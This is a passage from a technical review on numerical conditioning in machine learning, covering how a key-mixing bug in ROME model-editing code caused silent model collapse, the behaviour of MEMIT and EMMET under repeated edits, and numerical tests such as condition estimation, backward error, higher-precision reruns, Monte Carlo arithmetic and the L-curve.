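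Unrolling is also sensitive to negative curvature. With the same step size and number of steps, a flat direction gets a weight of 100, but one with a constant curvature of −0.1 would get a weight of about 220,000. SOURCE avoids this by using G, and it saves computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC, another unrolling method, differentiates through training. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because they are hard to scale to many queries.

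## Reported failures in model editing

Model editing changes a model's weights, for instance so that a language model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, whereas influence functions only estimate a change in weights. When the formula for the edit fails, the edited model can stop producing sensible text, and researchers may mistake this for a finding about how the model stores facts.

### Editing as a test of where facts are stored

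*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Meng and colleagues first gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's embeddings. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of this effect, so they hypothesised that the feed-forward blocks in middle layers store facts about subjects.

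They tested the hypothesis by editing the model. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which they took as confirmation of the hypothesis. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the correct answer was still more probable than the false one in 75.4 percent of tests, compared with 78.1 percent before editing.

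This reasoning treats the success of an edit as evidence about how the model stores a fact. If an edit breaks the model for a numerical reason, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't store the fact, or that the fact is tied to everything else stored in the model.

### The rank-one update

ROME edits the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W. It treats the block's intermediate vector as a key k and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. The columns of K are the existing keys, and the columns of V are their values. The derivation assumes that W is the least-squares fit to these pairs, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. To store a new value v under a key k, ROME computes the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖², the sum of squared errors on the old pairs, subject to Ŵk = v.

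Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector of multipliers. Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. If C is invertible, then Ŵ = W + ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The condition Ŵk = v determines Λ, and the result is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody has access to the true K, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 float32 keys collected on Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't affect the change, because the constant cancels.

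The inverse concentrates the change in directions where other keys are usually small. If C is diag(100, 1) and k is (1, 1), then kᵀC⁻¹ is (0.01, 1), so the key (0, 1) receives 99 percent of the change and the key (1, 0) receives 1 percent. As with whitening, this is useful if the small entry of C is accurate and harmful if it is noise.

The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is positive for every nonzero key because C is positive definite, and it can be small relative to the numerator only if C is ill-conditioned. By Kantorovich's inequality, the update is at most (κ + 1)/(2√κ) times as large as it would be if C were the identity, where κ is the condition number of C. This bound is 500 when κ is a million.

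### Edits that broke the model

A single ROME edit sometimes broke the whole model. The model might then repeat one word endlessly, fail at unrelated tasks and lose facts that earlier edits had inserted. Researchers called these disabling edits, and at first said that ROME couldn't edit certain facts safely.

Two papers independently found a more mundane cause. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that disabling edits had unusually large update matrices. They looked for a reason in the optimisation problem, found none, and then compared the formula with the released code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, examined the update's numerator and denominator separately. In GPT-2 XL, the numerator was about twice as large for edits that broke the model as for normal ones, but the denominator was about 240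 times smaller.

The code had mixed two versions of the key. To make edits work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over copies of the prompt that begin with random text. Call this average k̄, and call the key without any added text k₀. The code computed

(v − Wk₀) k̄ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

With two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero or negative. For example, let C be the identity, k̄ = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.001, 1). Using either key throughout would give a denominator of about 1, but mixing them gives 0.001. The update is the vector v − Wk₀ times the row (1000, 0), so the output for a unit input along the first axis changes by a thousand times the intended amount. C has a condition number of 1, so checking its conditioning would not have revealed the problem.

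Checking the residual would not have revealed the error either. Multiplying the update by k₀ cancels the denominator and leaves v − Wk₀, so the edited matrix maps k₀ exactly to v. The edit therefore works on the prompt a researcher would try first. Average scores also did not reveal the error. Gupta and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.92 percent with the original code over 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

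### Why only some facts were affected

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that broke the model had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and Yang and colleagues found that its keys differ sharply from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of the first position, so k̄ and k₀ point in very different directions. First tokens in ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys, so the cause was the subject's position rather than the fact being edited.

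Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral add a special token at the start of every text, which protects them from this failure. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also collapsed in 21 other cases among 21,919 facts, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Yang and colleagues do not explain these cases.

Using k̄ everywhere prevented the damage in all three models tested. The table gives the average absolute denominator under the original code, and the worst perplexity among the collapse cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

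| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | After original ROME | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

However, the corrected edits succeeded in only 5 percent of the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama 2. As the worked example shows, using k̄ throughout changes the output for k₀ by only a thousandth of the intended amount, so the model stays intact but the plain prompt still gets the old answer. When Yang and colleagues also put random text before the test prompts, success rose to between 91 and 100 percent, although at most a third of the edits carried over to paraphrases. The fix therefore removed the explosion, but one key still did not represent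 the subject in every position.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the opposite correction, with k₀ everywhere. They applied the same 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another.

| Keys in the formula | New answer preferred | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (original code) | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% | 57.5 |
| k̄ only | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 80.2 |
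| k₀ only | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% | 75.6 |

Both corrections prevented sudden collapse, but neither preserved facts about similar subjects well. The model had passed about 80 percent of the tests of those facts when edits were made separately. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that updates still grow and other abilities still decline over many edits.

### Many edits at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for inserting thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time with MEMIT, compared with 21.0 percent with ROME applied one fact at a time. Some of that gap may have come from the mixed keys, which were not reported until two years later.

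MEMIT drops the requirement that each edit hold exactly and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the desired changes in output, the update is

R K₁ᵀ (λΣ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The weight λ, typically 15,000, determines how strongly the update protects existing knowledge.

For a single edit, ROME's denominator becomes 1 + q, where q = kᵀ(λΣ)⁻¹k. This denominator is always at least 1, but the output moves only q/(1 + q) of the way to its target. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so kᵀΣ⁻¹k always averages 16,384 over the text used to estimate Σ. Dividing this average by λ gives a q of about 1.09, which would move the output 52 percent of the way. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, so later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

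Unlike damping, the weight λ can't make a singular Σ invertible, because multiplying a zero eigenvalue by 15,000 still gives zero. Σ is invertible only if the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL.

### How much text the covariance needs

MEMIT originally used about 44 million tokens per layer, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics processor. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested smaller amounts in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*. The minimum for a single edit is one key fewer than the key dimension, because the edited key supplies the last direction. Editing was clearly worse with this minimum, but with twice the minimum number of tokens, results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were nearly identical to those with 44 million.

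Random matrix theory predicts such a jump. If the true covariance is the identity, an estimate from 6,400 independent samples in 6,400 dimensions typically has a κ of nearly a billion. With twice as many samples, κ is only about 34. The estimate is therefore least reliable at the minimum number of samples needed to make it invertible.

Real keys are correlated, so more than the minimum number are needed. For Llama 2 7B, the matrix that MEMIT inverts was singular when the sample was only a few times the minimum and the batch contained fewer than ten edits. Gupta and colleagues added a small regularisation term to make it invertible. They recommend ten times the minimum, which is still less than 0.4 percent of the original 44 million tokens. ROME's 100,000 samples for GPT-2 XL were already about 16 times the minimum. Gupta and colleagues measured the edits and their effect on similar facts,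 but not the model's general abilities, so using a smaller sample may cause damage that these tests missed.

### Edits with nearly the same key

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, extended ROME to batches in a method called EMMET, which requires every edit to hold exactly. With the edited keys in the columns of K₁, its update is

R D⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹, where D = K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁.

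D has one row and one column per edit, and for a single edit it reduces to ROME's denominator. It is invertible whenever C is invertible and the edited keys are linearly independent. Gupta and colleagues found that D was often ill-conditioned, though invertibility was not a problem in practice.

Suppose C is the identity and the two keys are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). D is then the matrix B from the first section, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001) and a κ of about 40,000. If the two edits require different outputs, the update must magnify the difference between the keys a hundredfold. Nearly identical keys can easily arise. A token's vector in GPT-2 doesn't depend on later words, so two facts about the same subject can have exactly the same key if the subject opens both prompts.

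The fix was to add 0.1 times the identity to D. In the example, this lowers κ to about 21, but it also changes both keys by almost the same amount, about 95 percent of the average of the two requested changes. The damped method no longer satisfies the exact constraints that distinguish EMMET from MEMIT.

In fact, the damped formula is a version of MEMIT. An identity that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use to relate the methods gives

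(D + αI)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + αC)⁻¹,

so EMMET with α = 0.1 is MEMIT with a tenth of the covariance weight. This probably explains why Gupta and colleagues found the two methods almost equally good on batches of up to 10,000 edits, and why EMMET needed a larger weight to reach the same peak. They concluded that exact constraints bring no benefit. Their single-edit comparison is better evidence for this, because it used ROME itself, which scored 89.57 on GPT-2 XL against 89.51 for MEMIT.

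### Long sequences of edits

Even with consistent keys, repeated editing gradually damages a model. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this damage to the condition number κ of the edited weight matrix. They applied up to 200 edits to Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which uses a trained network to choose the update). κ rose rapidly under all three methods because the largest singular value grew while the smallest hardly changed. Between 10 and 200 edits, the largest singular value of the accumulated update rose from 7 to 58 for ROME and from 7 to 935 for MEMIT.

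Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, also found that the condition number κ and the norm of the edited matrix rose substantially in Llama 3 8B under ROME and MEMIT, and rose less under two newer methods, RECT and AlphaEdit. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) reports that the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the edited layer rose by 317 percent with ROME and 61 percent with MEMIT.

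Ma and colleagues argue that a high κ makes each later edit more harmful. They bound how far an old key would have to move for the edited matrix W to return its old value, and the bound increases with κ. But a running model multiplies by W and never inverts it. Changing W from diag(1, 0.01) to diag(1, 0.001) raises κ from 100 to 1,000, yet changes no output by more than 0.009 times the length of the key. In these experiments, κ grew because the updates were large, and large updates alter outputs regardless of κ, so the data don't show that conditioning itself causes the harm.

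Xu and colleagues multiply the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves its condition number κ and its norm unchanged. This alone doesn't preserve a model's abilities, because multiplying W by −1 also leaves both unchanged but flips the sign of every output of W. They choose the orthogonal matrix that best preserves old outputs while inserting the new ones. The method kept 95.73 percent of general abilities across three models.

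Liu and colleagues bound how fast the norm can grow over successive edits. If each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones, the bound grows linearly with the number of edits, with a slope proportional to 1/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the key matrix C. If the inverted matrix also includes the keys of earlier edits, the bound grows only logarithmically. The bound stays constant for their own method, which subtracts what earlier edits contribute and so gives the same result as making all the edits in one batch.

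These bounds assume that the desired changes in output never exceed a fixed size. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) does not impose this limit and, with C set to the identity, derives exponential growth in the expected squared norm under ROME-style updates. Liu and colleagues also note that the changes can grow with the weights near collapse. Liu and colleagues further assume that every eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ is at least some positive number, and state that this keeps the inversion well-conditioned. A minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ would satisfy this assumption but make the constant bound too large to be useful.

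In their experiments, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within about 2,000 sequential edits of Llama 3 8B. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits of Qwen3-8B, with its success rate falling only from 98.8 percent after 1,000 edits to 91.3 percent. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. However, the norm in the first edited layer still rose by a quarter, and the model kept its original answers to unrelated prompts in only 11.3 percent of tests after 1,000 edits and 8.8 percent after 10,000. Limiting updates after computing them, as Ma and colleagues propose, helped much less. With this change, a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits worked for only a few hundred more edits.

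The batch-equivalent method corrects the previous inverse of its key matrix after every edit and never recomputes it from scratch, so rounding errors can accumulate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may drift from the true batch solution as a result.

Conditioning can also improve as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracks the covariance matrix that an editor updates during editing and uses for whitening. The matrix's condition number κ fell substantially early on and then stabilised, so the first edits carried the greatest risk of magnifying poorly measured directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, κ rose again temporarily at around 400,000 edits. Of the two editors tested, UltraEdit degraded noticeably at that point, but StableEdit did not.

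## How to detect a silent failure

The faulty ROME edits in the previous section left a residual of zero, and they could occur even with a condition number of 1. Researchers found them through an unusually small denominator, but only after they thought to look at it. Numerical analysts have many tests for errors that raise no warning. Most take little computation, but each detects only some failures.

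### Every singular value, not just the rank

A rank count leaves out most of what matters for inversion. At the relative cutoff that PyTorch's pseudoinverse uses in float32, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has rank 4,096 whether its condition number κ is 2 or 2,000. A plot of all the singular values on a logarithmic scale shows this difference, and also shows whether the values have a gap between large and small, decline smoothly, or include a single tiny value like the one that LayerNorm's centring causes. The singular values should be computed in float64, because float32 rounding errors can look like genuine small singular values.

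Suppose five singular values lie just above the tolerance and five just below it. Meier and Nakatsukasa (2021), in *Fast Randomized Numerical Rank Estimation*, argue that including or excluding any of these ten does little harm. This is reasonable for compression, where leaving out a borderline direction adds an error no larger than about the tolerance. But a pseudoinverse magnifies each borderline direction it keeps by about one over the tolerance, so these directions could dominate the result.

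Checking the spectrum before whitening is more useful than checking it after. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Cain found covariance eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, which gives a κ of about 2,400. After whitening, the eigenvalues differed from 1 by only 0.000006 on average. This shows that the code correctly inverted the covariance it was given, but not that the covariance was accurate.

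The spectrum doesn't show whether a large κ comes only from rows of very different sizes, which is often harmless. It also doesn't show how sensitive the eigenvalues are to small changes in the matrix. Measuring that requires the pseudospectrum.

### Estimating κ for large matrices

A full decomposition takes too long for very large matrices, so condition estimators use the 1-norm, the largest sum of absolute values in any column. The condition number in this norm, ‖A‖₁‖A⁻¹‖₁, differs from κ by at most a factor of n for an n-by-n matrix. The hard part is estimating ‖A⁻¹‖₁ without computing the inverse.

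Higham and Tisseur (2000), in *A block algorithm for matrix 1-norm estimation*, describe the standard method, which Hager invented and Higham modified for LAPACK. It searches for the column of A⁻¹ with the largest sum:

1. Start with a vector x whose entries are all 1/n, and solve Ay = x.
2. Replace each entry of y with its sign, 1 or −1, to get a vector s, and solve Aᵀz = s.
3. Find the entry of z with the largest absolute value, set x to the unit vector for that position, and repeat until the estimate stops growing.

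For the matrix B with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), the first solve gives y = (0.5, 0), so the first estimate of ‖B⁻¹‖₁ is only 0.5. If we count zero as positive, s is (1, 1) and z is (1, 0), so the next step uses the first column of B⁻¹. That column is (10,001, −10,000), and its absolute values sum to 20,001, which is the exact norm. Multiplying by ‖B‖₁ gives about 40,000, which agrees with κ.

Each solve takes little computation once the software has factorised A. Higham and Tisseur report that LAPACK's estimate is almost always within a factor of 3 of the true value. Their version uses t starting vectors at once. On the inverses of 1,000 random 100-by-100 matrices, it came within 1 percent of the true norm in 86 percent of cases with t = 1 and 99 percent with t = 5. According to the notes to SciPy's implementation, in the copy that Debian distributes, it needs about 4t matrix-vector products.

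The estimate of ‖A⁻¹‖₁ is always a lower bound, so a large estimate proves that a matrix is ill-conditioned, but a small one doesn't prove that it is safe to invert. Higham and Tisseur point out that for any fixed starting vectors, the method underestimates the norm of some matrices by an arbitrarily large factor, because it tries fewer than n directions. Random starting vectors make this unlikely for any particular matrix.

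Other approaches have similar trouble with the smallest singular values. *Spectral Condition-Number Estimation of Large Sparse Matrices* (2013) found that one general-purpose solver failed to detect very ill-conditioned matrices. The paper's own method sometimes reached its limit of a million iterations without converging.

Randomised methods work better for the largest singular values. Meier and Nakatsukasa multiply a matrix by random matrices on both sides to get a much smaller one, called a sketch, whose singular values are about the same size as the largest ones of the original. With a sketch of width 500, this takes roughly 200 times fewer operations than a full decomposition of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, ignoring constant factors. In *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) note that many randomised methods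 can reduce their chance of failure to 10⁻¹⁰ with little extra computation. But neither a sketch nor a randomised singular value decomposition estimates the smallest singular values, so these methods can't show that a matrix is safe to invert.

The largest eigenvalue c of G is enough to bound the condition number κ of G + λI, the damped curvature matrix used in influence functions. No eigenvalue of G + λI is below λ, so κ is at most 1 + c/λ. The power method estimates c by repeatedly multiplying a vector by G. Epperly and colleagues explain that the starting vector should be random because, for any fixed choice, some matrices have a top eigenvector perpendicular to it. The method then misses the largest eigenvalue.

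### Backward error

The backward error of a computed solution is the smallest relative change in the data that would make the solution exact. For an approximate solution y of Ax = b, *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* gives a formula that Rigal and Gaches derived in the 1960s:

η = ‖b − Ay‖ / (‖A‖ ‖y‖ + ‖b‖).

Computing the backward error η of an approximate solution to Ax = b takes one matrix-vector product, plus the norm of A. Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the relative forward error is at most about η times the condition number κ.

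Kahan's two-equation system shows why both the backward error and the condition number κ are necessary. The candidate solution (0.9911, −0.4870) has a backward error of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But κ is about 250 million, and the product of the two is about 1.3, so the rule doesn't guarantee any correct digits. The candidate's actual relative error is 0.64.

*What Is Backward Error?* also notes that a solution is as good as one can expect if its backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data. If the data carry bfloat16 rounding errors of up to 0.4 percent and κ is 1,000, completely different solutions can meet this standard.

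A large backward error indicates an unstable algorithm or a solver that stopped too early, but backward error can't reveal that the researcher solved the wrong equation. In the influence-function experiment with 32 training gradients, the residual and κ were both small even though the damping had almost removed the effect of curvature.

### Rerunning in higher precision

Repeating a calculation in float64 can reveal silent failures, but it takes twice the memory, and many graphics processors do float64 arithmetic much more slowly. *SenseAlign* (2026), a study of models that combine vision and touch, reports this test for a baseline method called StatA. In float32, StatA visibly failed on some batches, returning infinite or undefined values. On one dataset, switching to float64 also changed 10,438 of the 23,744 predictions in batches that had looked normal. On another, float32 never produced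 an invalid value, yet 399 of 3,395 predictions changed.

The numerical precision at which the model runs can also affect the results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ran the same language model at three precisions and compared the verdicts on individual episodes. The bfloat16 verdicts agreed with the float32 ones in 88.4 percent of cases and the float16 verdicts in 89.6 percent, both below the study's preset threshold of 95 percent. In such a study, an apparent difference of a few percentage points between two conditions could therefore come from rounding.

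Differences between activations are especially vulnerable to rounding error. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, added two fine-tuning updates to one model and measured how they interfere. The measure takes the activation with both updates, subtracts the activation with each update alone, and adds the activation with neither. These four vectors nearly cancel, so if each is stored to only a few digits, the result is mostly rounding error. In bfloat16, the interference generated within the layers was almost the same for every pair of tasks, which looked like a general law. When recomputed in float32, it was only 14 to 23 percent as large and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Zhu concluded that 75 to 90 percent of the original measurement was rounding error.

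The calculation must stay in higher precision until the end. An early version of the code for *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) converted float64 activations to float32 before subtracting them, so the differences had only float32 accuracy.

Higher precision also can't supply digits missing from the stored data. If the singular matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1/3, 1) is stored in float16, converting it to float64 or any higher precision before inverting it gives the same meaningless inverse.

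### Random changes the size of rounding errors

Perturbing the stored numbers does expose this problem. If we randomly change each entry of the float16 copy by up to 0.05 percent, the size of float16's rounding errors, every entry in the inverse changes sign in about a third of the runs.

Monte Carlo arithmetic applies this idea to a whole calculation. Parker's *Monte Carlo arithmetic* proposed rounding at random and limiting the number of significant digits by random perturbation. In the version that *Numerical Stability of DeepGOPlus Inference* (2022) uses, the software replaces a number x with

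x + 2^(e−t) ξ,

where e is the binary exponent of x, t is the number of binary digits to simulate, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. The user repeats the calculation several times and keeps only the digits on which the runs agree. *Verificarlo* (2015) presents a compiler that inserts these perturbations automatically. Another tool, Verrou, does so without recompiling the program.

Chen (2026), in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators*, introduces noisefloat, which offers a related test for PyTorch and similar libraries. It runs s copies of a calculation side by side, three by default, and rounds each operation randomly up or down. It estimates the number of reliable decimal digits as

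log₁₀( √s |m| / (τσ) ),

where m is the average of the copies, σ is their standard deviation, and τ is a statistical constant, about 4.3 for three copies at 95 percent confidence.

Chen's example is 9x⁴ − y⁴ + 2y² with x = 10,864 and y = 18,817. The exact value is 1, but ordinary float64 arithmetic gives 2. Float64 can compute every step exactly except y⁴, which is too large for its last digits to fit. Rounding y⁴ down gives a final answer of 2, and rounding it up gives −14. If three copies give 2, 2 and −14, the formula returns a negative number, which means no digit is reliable. But if the copies choose their rounding directions independently, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and noisefloat will treat the result as fully stable. With ten copies, the chance of this falls to 0.2 percent.

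Chen's tool can't inspect the steps inside fused operations, which perform many steps in a single call, but for matrix products it can perturb the inputs instead. Interpretability researchers can do the same by hand by adding random errors to the weights, at the size of the storage format's rounding errors, and repeating the analysis about 20 times. As explained earlier, unstable results matter for an explanation only if the added errors barely change the model's behaviour.

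Zhu ran a version of this test on activations. The code changed the four stored vectors by half a unit in their last digit and carried the changes through the subtraction in float64 to get a noise floor. Zhu treated any layer whose measurement fell below its floor as uninterpretable. The code also checked that four runs with identical settings agreed in every bit, and that quantities expected to be exactly zero were. An early version of the floor calculation failed because float32 rounded the floor to zero.

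### Sweeping the cutoff and the damping

A sweep repeats the analysis with cutoffs or damping values spread over several orders of magnitude. The researcher plots the conclusion, such as which layer has the lowest rank, against the cutoff or damping value. Once the singular value decomposition has been computed, testing another cutoff or damping value takes little extra computation. If a gap separates the large and small singular values, the conclusion should stay the same across the gap. If the conclusion changes steadily with the cutoff or damping value, the data alone do not determine it.

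*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four ways of inverting the covariance matrix of language-model activations in a detector of harmful prompts. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100. The scores in the last column appear to be based on only 100 training examples.

| Inversion | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Scarce data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
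| No regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Damping of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

The plain inverse performs badly, but the other three methods are within 1.4 points of each other on the full data, so the choice among them hardly matters there. The paper says Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage is especially useful when data are scarce, but its table shows that fixed damping did better in that case.

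Researchers should set the range of a damping sweep relative to the covariance's eigenvalues, and report the damping the same way. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) adds a small damping, such as 0.0001, because it has far fewer samples than dimensions. That value would be negligible if the eigenvalues were near 1, but would dominate if most of them were near 0.000001.

*SEAM* (2026), a machine-learning paper on scientific models, states its pseudoinverse cutoff and warns the user if the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained singular value exceeds 10¹⁰. This warning could never appear in float32. The cutoff removes every singular value below n times machine epsilon times the largest, where n is the matrix's larger dimension, so the ratio stays below about 8 million divided by n. A warning threshold has to be below the largest ratio that the number format and cutoff allow.

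### The Picard condition and the L-curve

Researchers who deblur images have long had to decide how many singular values to trust. The least-squares solution of Ax = b has components βᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of A and βᵢ is the component of b along the corresponding output direction. Hansen's *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems* states the discrete Picard condition, which requires |βᵢ| to decay faster than σᵢ when there is no noise. If it doesn't, the directions that A shrinks most dominate the solution.

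With noisy data, |βᵢ| usually falls at first as i increases, then levels off at the size of the noise. *Estimation of the Regularization Parameter in Linear Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (2016) calls the point where it levels off the Picard parameter. Components beyond that point contain mostly noise, and dividing them by smaller and smaller singular values magnifies that noise.

In the earlier example of reversing a relation's map, the singular values were 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and the target components were 3, 1 and 0.1. Dividing each component by its singular value gives 3, 10 and 100, so the condition fails. We therefore have a reason to use a low rank even before trying any edits. The ratios don't determine which rank makes the edit succeed, because that also depends on how far the linear map stays accurate.

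The L-curve helps in choosing the damping. It plots the length of the solution against the length of the residual for a range of damping values, with both axes logarithmic. Where the damping is too strong, the residual grows while the length of the solution barely changes, and where it is too weak, the solution grows while the residual barely falls. The curve often has a corner between these two parts. Hansen recommends the damping at that corner, which software can find as the point of greatest curvature.

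Hansen adds λ² rather than λ, so the λ values here are square roots of the damping. In one example, λ = 2 gave a residual of length 6.9 and λ = 0.02 gave one of 0.062. Reducing λ to 0.003 lowered the residual only to 0.061, but the solution was under-damped. As with CAST's fitted maps, the solution with the smallest residual was the wrong one to choose.

The L-curve can also fail. Hansen tested it on a problem with 64 unknowns and a known answer. For one solution it gave λ = 0.000012, close to the best value of 0.000038. For a much smoother solution it gave 0.000017, but the best value was 0.022, more than a thousand times larger. The method also tends to over-damp as problems grow, although in Hansen's models with up to 100,000 unknowns λ was at most about twice its best value.

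Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, compared the L-curve with generalised cross-validation, which chooses the damping that gives the best predictions of left-out data. According to Hansen's summary, cross-validation usually came closer to the best value when it worked, but it occasionally failed, and it damped far too little when the errors were correlated. Errors in activations are likely to be correlated, so this comparison favours the L-curve for interpretability.

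### Problems with known answers

Standard test matrices can reveal errors in the code itself. *Algorithm 694* (Higham, 1991) provides 45 of them, each with adjustable parameters, including ill-conditioned matrices, rank-deficient matrices, and some whose inverses or eigenvalues are known exactly. A simple test matrix with 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it, whose inverse is known exactly, would have exposed the unstable inverse in Qwen3.6's linear attention.

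Results on a test matrix are weak evidence about a particular model, because the matrix's singular values may be very different from the model's. A planted problem, where the researcher knows the answer in advance, is closer to the real case. The matrix A is either the model's own matrix or one built from its measured singular values and random singular vectors. The researcher chooses an answer x, computes b = Ax in float64, adds noise of a realistic size, and checks whether the normal pipeline recovers x. If the pipeline rounds its inputs, the test should round them too, or it will miss that source of error.

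One could test whether CAST's dip in effective rank at GPT-2's middle layers comes from the pseudoinverse. The test gives the code a layer's inputs H as both input and output. The correct map is then the identity, which doesn't compress anything, but the code computes H⁺H, whose rank is the number of directions that the cutoff kept. If the effective rank at layer 3 is still about 323, the cutoff explains the dip.

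Passing a planted test shows that the method can recover that answer under that noise. Real data may have correlated errors or may not follow a linear map.

### Errors that higher precision cannot fix

A covariance matrix computed from 200 prompts contains sampling noise, which computing in float64 doesn't remove. Repeating the analysis on different samples shows roughly how large the noise is. The most common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original data with replacement. For text, researchers should draw whole documents, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

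*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applied the bootstrap to circuits, which are small parts of a model identified as responsible for a behaviour. The overlap score between circuits from different resamples averaged 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their parts. The results were less stable in larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even swapping examples for others with the same meaning can change a circuit substantially, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. Finding circuits doesn't require inverting a matrix, so unstable results alone don't point to ill-conditioning.

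The bootstrap exaggerates ill-conditioning in covariance matrices because a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct original samples. With two samples per dimension, a resample has about 1.3 distinct ones per dimension, which makes its covariance much worse conditioned. Leaving out a tenth of the documents at a time distorts the estimate less, and collecting more text is better still. Holstege and colleagues instead use a shrinkage method that corrects each eigenvalue separately. This reduces the effect of sampling noise, but it leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so it can't correct errors in their directions.

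Resampling also misses errors that occur in the same way every time, such as the cutoff that may have caused CAST's dip.

A badly posed question is harder to detect, because the arithmetic and the data can both be free of errors. For example, cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates, and more precision or data can't determine which coordinates are right. The researcher has to say what the similarity is supposed to predict and then test that prediction, for instance by adding each vector to the model's activations and comparing the outputs.

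### A whitened cosine, tested from start to finish

Suppose activations have the covariance C = diag(1, 0.0001), and a researcher wants to know whether the concept vectors a = (1, 0.01) and b = (1, −0.01) are similar. Before whitening, their cosine is 0.9998. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops to 0.

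The new result depends entirely on the small eigenvalue. If it were 0.0002 instead, the square of each second coordinate would be 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5 after whitening, and the cosine would be (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. With the original covariance and a damping of λ, the cosine is

(p − q) / (p + q), where p = 1/(1 + λ) and q = 0.0001/(0.0001 + λ).

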